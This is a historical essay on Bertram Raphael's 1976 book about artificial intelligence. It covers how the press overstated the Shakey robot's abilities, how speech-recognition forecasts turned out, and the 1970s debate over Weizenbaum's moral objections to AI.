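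Raphael describes several other robots, most of which worked with blocks or toys. A robot at Hitachi looked at an engineering drawing and built the structure from blocks. One at MIT copied a structure it had seen, and one at Stanford University picked up blocks in response to spoken directions. Freddy, at the University of Edinburgh, spread out a jumble of parts so it could see each one, then assembled a toy car and a toy boat. But he reports that Stanford's machine had moved on to assembling a real water pump, and that an industrial arm at SRI could feel its way as it packed pumps into a case.

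### How magazines and newspapers described Shakey

Raphael's account of the ramp is a little too smooth. He writes that Shakey "realized" it could not reach the box, calls it "he," and doesn't mention how often the task failed. Journalists went much further. Brad Darrach, in *Shaky, the first electronic person* (*Life*, November 20, 1970), described watching the robot roll down a corridor at about four miles an hour, look through each open door, and find the platform in the fourth room. He felt gooseflesh when he sensed that it was thinking the same thing he was. He wrote that it noticed a gap between the ramp and the platform and nudged the ramp to close it.

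Some of this is hard to believe. Rosen had written only four months earlier that the robot had no suitable feedback during the ramp task, although perhaps SRI had improved it by the time Darrach visited. Moravec (1998), in *Robot*, says Shakey took hours to make and carry out a plan, and then only "on a very good day." In a history of the project, Kuipers and colleagues estimate that it probably never covered a total of one kilometer in its working life, a distance that would have taken it less than ten minutes at the four miles an hour Darrach gave.

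Darrach also quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years." Minsky later disputed the quotation. Other researchers told Darrach that fifteen years was more realistic, so the magazine cannot have invented all the optimism.

The Boston Globe published another generous account of Shakey in July 1973, and Edmund Berkeley repeated it when he introduced Raphael's book in the September 1976 issue of *Computers and People*. According to this account, Shakey could observe the doors and windows of an office and then obey an order to go three doors down the corridor and block that room's door with a box, without needing further instruction.

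Raphael corrected this in a letter in the October issue of *Computers and People*. He wrote that Shakey had "never achieved the level of competence" that the Globe described. Even at its best, it worked only in a sterile "play-pen" of walls, doorways, painted baseboards and a few simple wooden blocks. It had about a dozen built-in abilities, such as TURN, PUSH and CLIMB-RAMP, which the planning programs could combine. It accepted fewer than 30 words, rather than the roughly 100 Darrach had reported, and only in perfectly typed phrases. Raphael wrote that responsible scientists thought an independent robot for normal human surroundings was premature, "probably by at least several decades."

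He still considered the project a success because the researchers had learned how to combine planning, vision and some language in one machine, and how hard it was to produce even trivial abilities. Berkeley drew a different lesson from the letter, suggesting in an editorial about raccoons and squirrels that robot builders should imitate the old animal brain, which does many things at once, before the newer human one. It was a good suggestion. In the 1980s Rodney Brooks at MIT built insect-like robots that ran several simple behaviors at once without a detailed model of the world like Shakey's.

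### Answering questions before 1980

Raphael thought the first practical question-answering systems would probably be in use before 1980, each limited to one subject. He was narrowly right. In the late 1970s, IBM researchers installed a program at the city hall in White Plains, New York, where planners used it to ask about land use in ordinary English. It answered roughly two-thirds of their questions in 1978. Raphael's center at SRI built LADDER, which answered questions about ships for the US Navy, but it was closer to an experiment than a working service.

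Raphael was far too optimistic about the next step. He expected the four abilities of his ideal system to begin to come together "in the next few years," in the first complete question-answering systems. But programs that combined all four did not reach the public until the chatbots of the 2020s. Researchers had succeeded with each ability separately, so he thought they could soon combine them, but combining them was much of the difficulty.

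Raphael's broader forecast, that within about two decades computers would be almost as easy to get as telephones, was sensible but too early. In 1997 about 37 percent of American households had a computer and about 94 percent had a telephone. Most computer users neither learned programming nor spoke to their computers in English, the two possibilities he considered. They bought finished programs and chose commands from menus with a mouse, which Douglas Engelbart had developed at SRI and demonstrated in 1968.

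### A thousand words by the late 1970s

In 1970 a committee of computer and acoustics scientists launched a program to build a speech-understanding system. Raphael reports that the goal was a system with a vocabulary of at least 1,000 words that could hold a reasonably meaningful conversation on one subject by the late 1970s. In 1975 the systems had a little over 100 words and were very slow, but he thought they could grow to 1,000 without major new technical difficulties and called the outlook "extremely promising."

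Carnegie-Mellon met the vocabulary target in September 1976, the month *Computers and People* began printing Raphael's chapter. Its program Harpy, built by Bruce Lowerre and Raj Reddy, had 1,011 words and understood about 95 percent of its test sentences. Raphael had given more attention to a California project that started from Winograd's program and to another project in Massachusetts. Dennis Klatt, who reviewed the whole research program in 1977, reported that the California system understood 24 percent of its test sentences and the Massachusetts system 44 percent.

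The comparison is a little unfair to the other systems, because they allowed more varied sentences. Harpy succeeded partly because its grammar tightly limited what a speaker could say. On average, only about 33 of the 1,011 words could come next. Its designers built a single network containing every sentence the grammar permitted, with the possible pronunciations of each word. The program compared the sound with paths through this network and dropped the poor matches as it went. Its success strongly supported Raphael's view that expectation makes recognition possible, but Harpy narrowed the choices without much of the understanding that he thought this required. It also handled only single requests, mostly for information about AI papers, so nobody had a meaningful conversation with it.

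The program's sponsors wanted this work to lead to useful, economically practical speech-understanding systems in the 1980s. Their target was about ten years too early. Commercial products in the 1980s mostly recognized isolated words, so speakers had to pause after each one. In 1988 Kai-Fu Lee's Sphinx, also from Carnegie-Mellon, recognized continuous speech with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words from speakers it had not been trained on, but it was a research system. Consumers could first buy a program for continuous dictation in 1997, when Dragon NaturallySpeaking came out.

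These programs typed what people said without understanding it. They predicted words largely by counting which words tend to follow which in large collections of text. A program can learn this way that "you" will probably follow "thank," without any information about what the words mean. Raphael was right that sounds alone were not enough, but he wrongly assumed that the missing help had to come from grammar, meaning and reasoning about the subject. Simple statistics turned out to provide a good deal of it.

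### Robots were slow, as he expected

Raphael's forecasts about robots were his most cautious and have held up best. Funding for the robot Shakey ended in 1972, and by 1976 it was "rusting away" in a corner of his office. In his letter to *Computers and People*, he imagined what it would have become by then if the funding had continued. It would have one or two arms, understand simple spoken commands, travel office hallways, perhaps use the elevator, and fetch supplies or deliver mail "with some human assistance." It would still fail when someone rearranged the furniture, and it would need a million-dollar computer dedicated to it.

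That imaginary robot took much longer to arrive. Kuipers and colleagues report that three robots at Carnegie Mellon, called CoBots, had traveled a combined 1,000 kilometers autonomously through the university's multi-floor buildings by November 2014. CoBots had no arms, so they asked people to press elevator buttons. By then, 38 years after the letter, robots could do the errands he had described, with about as much help as he had expected.

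Raphael had been more hopeful about factories. In 1972 he thought that adding even trivial perception to existing industrial machines could very quickly make them much more valuable. The distinction was reasonable, because a factory can make a machine's surroundings predictable by putting the same part in the same place each time, which isn't possible in an office full of people. Mars turned out to be easier than an office in one respect, because there are no people there to move things. In his letter, he mentioned work on a vehicle that might one day leave a Viking spacecraft to explore the planet. The Viking landers of 1976 carried no such vehicle, but NASA's first Mars rover arrived in 1997, and a later one, Curiosity, plans routes with a descendant of the A* search method.

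By 2026 computers can transcribe ordinary speech, talk about almost any subject, and describe photographs of cluttered rooms. They learn what to expect by training on huge collections of text, recordings and images, so researchers no longer have to write most of it down. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, and mobile robots move goods around warehouses. Household robots have developed more slowly because people leave clutter about and rearrange the furniture, a difficulty Raphael pointed out in 1976.

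## How was the book received, and how did it differ from other AI books of the 1970s?

Edmund Berkeley reviewed the book favorably in his editorial for the September 1976 issue of Computers and People. He wrote that Raphael "knows how to explain vividly and well," called the book a "milestone" in recording the evolution of a thinking computer that "will rival man," and recommended it to every library, including those with no special interest in computers.

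Berkeley's praise needs some discounting. He was printing much of Chapter 6 in the same issue, with Freeman's permission. He had also believed for decades that machines could think, and had published *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think* in 1949. And he had a related project to promote. In that issue, he and three colleagues described GENIE, a program that turned instructions in ordinary English into computer programs. In their example, GENIE turned instructions for a payroll clerk into programs in FORTRAN, COBOL and other languages that calculated take-home pay. They expected that many people would no longer need to learn a programming language, which Raphael also hoped, but they admitted that GENIE's programs did not all give the same results.

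Berkeley was right about the explanations, as the chapter he printed shows. His forecast about rivaling man is much less well supported, because Raphael spends a good part of that chapter on what the programs could not do. Berkeley's is the only opinion of the book from that time that is easy to find, and one friendly editor's view isn't enough to establish what reviewers in general thought.

The two magazines that printed extracts give some idea of who read Raphael. *Computers and People*, formerly *Computers and Automation*, was aimed largely at people who worked with computers. Its September issue also had articles on business systems, graphing, and the threat that electronic banking posed to privacy. *Creative Computing* was more for teachers, students and hobbyists, many of whom wrote programs for fun. Raphael expected housewives and doctors to use computers, but neither magazine was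 aimed mainly at them, so the extracts may have reached mostly people who needed less persuading.

Raphael's paperback reached a ninth printing, which suggests steady sales, although the bookseller's listing gives neither the printing's date nor the number of copies. Later readers have also used the book as a history. Cyberneticzoo's page about Shakey, *1967*, recommends pages 275 to 288 as a good summary of the project. In those pages, Raphael writes that the second version of Shakey kept almost the same vehicle but replaced practically everything else, and that the robot gave its last public demonstration in the summer of 1973.

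### Another Freeman book from 1976

Freeman also published Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976, and Berkeley printed part of it in the April issue of *Computers and People*. Berkeley found it full of insights and sweeping statements, some of them "wide open to serious questioning, starting with 'How do you know?'" The claim by Raphael's admirers that a computer will rival man was open to the same question.

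Weizenbaum agreed with Raphael more than one might expect. He spent two chapters explaining that computers are universal machines, which can in a certain sense do anything, so he too rejected the arithmetic myth. He also rejected the simple version of the stupid-computer myth. He called the truism that a computer can do only what someone tells it to do "problematical," because there are many ways to tell a computer something. The two disagreed mainly about what people should do with such a machine.

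Raphael begins his Creative Computing article by regretting that most people never consider how smarter computers might help them, and he ends it by listing ways they could. In education, computers could demonstrate the laws of physics on a screen and hold tutorial conversations. In medicine, they could model processes in the body and draw conclusions from large numbers of facts about diseases and drugs. In industry, they could schedule work, inspect products and direct assembly, and in science they could simplify equations and analyze chemical compounds. Raphael concludes that the potential benefits are "limited only by our imaginations." He observes that society is becoming more dependent on computers for bookkeeping but doesn't treat this as a problem, and he mentions higher productivity but not the workers whose jobs the machines might take.

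Weizenbaum thought imagination was the wrong limit. He argued that people and machines differ, and that "there are certain tasks which computers ought not be made to do," whether or not they can do them. So a successful demonstration, such as an excellent computer judge, could not answer his objection, because he would still ask whether anyone should use it.

Weizenbaum's best-known example came from ELIZA, his conversation program, which people treated as a sympathetic listener. In 1966 Kenneth Colby and two colleagues suggested that a computer system might one day treat several hundred psychiatric patients an hour, which appalled Weizenbaum. Colby also wrote the paranoid program that Raphael cited as an example of real understanding, so Raphael and Weizenbaum differed sharply over Colby's work. Weizenbaum was more concerned with how confiding in such a program would affect people than with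 what the program contained.

### How AI researchers answered Weizenbaum

Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, tried to work out exactly what the argument was. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, reduced it to roughly this:

1. It is wrong to treat people, or to get others to treat them, as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because no language can describe some parts of human experience.
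3. Therefore, it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

Buchanan objected that the first premise is hard to apply, since treating people as anonymous is sometimes desirable, as in voting. Weizenbaum's conclusion also doesn't follow unless he shows that using a computer for a task would make people treat one another, or themselves, as objects. A blood-pressure cuff has no understanding of a patient, but a doctor who uses one doesn't treat the patient as less than a whole person. Such an effect seems unlikely for payroll but at least plausible for psychotherapy.

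Weizenbaum made roughly this distinction himself in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), his answer to a hostile review by McCarthy, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory. He conceded that a surgeon needs some psychological distance from the patient to cut into living flesh. But he argued that the surgeon should still remember that the patient is a whole person, and that nobody should lead the patient to regard himself as a mere object, as he feared therapy by computer would.

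McCarthy couldn't see what was wrong with a computer therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, while doing terrible harm. This is a good reply to anyone who counts only the symptoms relieved, but it doesn't show that computer therapy does comparable harm. Lobotomy destroys brain tissue, and surgeons could see the damage in their patients. Weizenbaum was predicting damage to people's image of themselves, and he had little evidence for it beyond how people had reacted to ELIZA.

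In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist who had worked with AI researchers at Stanford, asked whether ELIZA's users were really confused, or whether many of them knew that they were at best talking to themselves and found it useful anyway. He compared using the program to reading a book, since in therapy the patient has to do most of the work. He was skeptical that the program would help patients, but he wanted someone to test it. A trial could settle whether patients felt better, but finding out whether they had come to think of themselves as machines would require a different measure and a much longer study.

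Buchanan's second premise also needs qualifying, because Weizenbaum didn't think computers would necessarily be less intelligent than people. He wrote that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. He claimed that a computer would learn from different experiences than a person does, so its intelligence would always be alien to ours in some human affairs. Lederberg, who thought Weizenbaum had predicted that machines would never match human imagination, found this argument the most persuasive part of Weizenbaum's book. He agreed that compassion and judgment need a lifetime of being human, which for him included having "shared love."

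This seems right, but it supports a narrower rule than Weizenbaum wanted. Although a computer that has never been ill may be bad at judging how much pain a treatment is worth, it can still be good at detecting drug interactions. Most of Raphael's medical examples are of this second kind. His tutorial conversations are harder to classify, because a good teacher has to notice when a pupil is discouraged as well as wrong.

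The replies were strongest on which research to stop. Weizenbaum wanted scientists to renounce projects that have "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects." Buchanan pointed out that this would rule out almost any interesting work in energy, communication or transportation. Weizenbaum had also asked why anyone should have to explain an objection to treating life as an object. Buchanan thought this was irresponsible, since the public can't make informed decisions about research if scientists won't give reasons. He also found little comfort in the advice to follow one's inner voice, because nobody knows what another person will believe is right.

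Buchanan did accept that computers could be dangerous in the hands of managers who don't understand them. He proposed designing programs that can show how they reached a solution and answer questions about their assumptions, so that a person can overrule them. He was helping to develop one such program, MYCIN, which advised doctors on bacterial infections. When MYCIN asked for a fact about the patient, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply.

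Lederberg, by contrast, doubted that people could write out in detail the programs needed for some of the hardest problems, and thought such programs would have to grow from simpler beginnings. He wrote that we might then solve problems without understanding how, and that we should trust each program only after testing it, as we would an experiment. Today's large neural networks are much closer to what Lederberg expected. Their designers write the training procedure but not most of what the network learns, and typing WHY produces a plausible explanation that may not match what the network did. The safeguard Buchanan proposed is therefore hardest to provide in the most capable systems.

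The argument was often bad-tempered. Weizenbaum complained that McCarthy had attributed Weizenbaum's book to "new left" politics and to quarrels over jobs at MIT. Benjamin Kuipers, an AI researcher who much later helped write a history of Shakey, thought that Weizenbaum's own harsh attacks on colleagues obscured some important concerns. When *Physics Today* published McCarthy's opinion of the book, Greenberger (1977), a physicist at City College in New York, objected that the reviewer should have been knowledgeable but uninvolved. His objection was reasonable, but he wasn't neutral either. He thought Weizenbaum had made an excellent case that McCarthy's life's work dealt with trivial aspects of an important problem. Lederberg wrote his review for *The New York Times Book Review*, which accepted it but, as far as he knew, never printed it. The text survives partly because he emailed it to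 McCarthy in March 1976.

Weizenbaum's book has lasted well. Penguin reissued it in 1984, and the German translation reached its fifteenth edition in 2020 (Sarasin, 2022). The comparison with Raphael's book isn't entirely fair, because a moral argument about computers doesn't go out of date as quickly as a survey of what they can do.

### Who would use a machine that understands speech?

Raphael and Weizenbaum both wrote about the speech-understanding program of the 1970s, which probably offers the clearest comparison between them. In the October extract in *Computers and People*, Raphael measures its progress by vocabulary and speed. Weizenbaum wanted to know who was paying for it and why. He wrote that its chief sponsor, the Defense Department, saw it as a long step toward a fully automated battlefield, and he expected governments and other large organizations to use speech recognition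 for eavesdropping. He cited a *New York Times* report from August 1975 that the National Security Agency was already using computers to sort through cable and telex messages leaving the United States. He thought the agency left out telephone calls only because computers couldn't yet understand speech.

Lederberg agreed that speech-recognition machines might make large-scale wiretapping irresistible. But he thought they might also free millions of office workers from transcribing other people's words, and he didn't share Weizenbaum's confidence about which innovations were dangerous. Both men turned out to be right. Dictation software is now common, and in 2015 The Intercept published leaked documents showing that the NSA had used speech recognition to make recorded calls searchable. Lederberg's point about the difficulty of choosing among innovations still stands, since the same one did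 both. But Weizenbaum asked good questions about sponsors and users, and a reader could finish Raphael's account of speech without thinking of them.

Raphael almost certainly knew about the military interest, because his own robot began with it. The 1965 proposal for Shakey, which Cyberneticzoo reproduces in *1967*, was called "Application of Intelligent Automata to Reconnaissance." Its long-range goal was to develop machines that could gather and transmit information "in a hostile environment" between 1970 and 1980. Shakey never came close to this goal, but SRI had sought the money for a much less cheerful purpose than the uses Raphael lists.

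He must also have heard the worry that people might lose control of intelligent machines. Brad Darrach's 1970 article in *Life*, which named Raphael as one of Shakey's leaders, quoted Marvin Minsky as fearing that "man's limited mind" might not be able to control such immense mentalities. (Minsky disputed another quotation in the same article.) Raphael doesn't discuss loss of control or misuse in either magazine extract. The extracts show which benefits he chose to advertise, but he may have discussed the risks in another chapter.

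### Dreyfus, Boden and McCorduck

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the Berkeley philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI was failing for reasons of principle. AI researchers assumed that intelligence consists of applying rules to separate facts. Dreyfus thought that people rely instead on bodily skills and a sense of what matters in a situation, which nobody could fully write down as facts. In the case of Mr. Pollack and his tire chains, Raphael would say that a program needs more general knowledge to see that the links are the important part. Dreyfus would answer that Mr. Pollack sees this because he has hands and wants to get out of the snow.

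Dreyfus identified a real weakness in the programs Raphael describes, but he drew too large a conclusion from it. Computers have since learned to do many things that nobody had managed to write down as rules, without growing up with human bodies. His worry about risk was closer to Weizenbaum's. He was less afraid of superintelligent computers than of people who come to think of themselves as machines.

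Dreyfus's book was less technical than Raphael's about how programs work, but more demanding in its philosophy. The psychologist Edward Crossman still recommended it to beginners. In *The Kiss and the Promise*, a review for a journal of behavioral psychology, he called it a much-needed introduction to AI and praised how carefully Dreyfus guides the reader. Raphael was therefore competing for new readers with Dreyfus, who thought the field was mistaken.

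Margaret Boden's *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Man* (1977) is closer to Raphael's book in outlook. Boden, a philosopher and psychologist at the University of Sussex, wanted to find out what AI could teach us about the human mind. At 537 pages, her book is much longer than Raphael's. She explained programs in great detail, mostly in prose rather than in code or mathematics, and also covered neurosis, creativity and the social effects of AI. She hoped that AI would make people seem less like mere mechanisms, because its programs contain goals and beliefs, which physics and chemistry leave out. Her hope is nearly the opposite of Weizenbaum's fear, and Raphael only hints at it in his one sentence about computer models of the mind.

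Not all philosophers were won over. In *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Man* (1979), a review in the Royal Institute of Philosophy's journal, the reviewer dismissed Turing's argument about thinking machines in a few words and admitted that this was flippant. The reviewer added that a proper treatment would take sustained analysis, for which most AI workers had neither the time nor the inclination, "nor perhaps the philosophic stamina." Raphael would have been an easy target for this complaint, because he moved quickly from the two myths to working programs.

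Pamela McCorduck was a writer rather than a scientist, and her *Machines Who Think* (1979), also from Freeman, is a history. She interviewed the field's founders and described their personalities and quarrels along with their programs. Her memoir, *This Could Be Important* (McCorduck, 2019), gives whole chapters to Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and Edward Feigenbaum, and one to "Dissenters." Raphael's book explains more about how programs work, such as how one could work out the number of John's fingers, but *Machines Who Think* contains much more about the case against them. McCorduck was fond of AI and its researchers, but she devoted a chapter to the fight over Dreyfus and also discussed Weizenbaum's moral objections.
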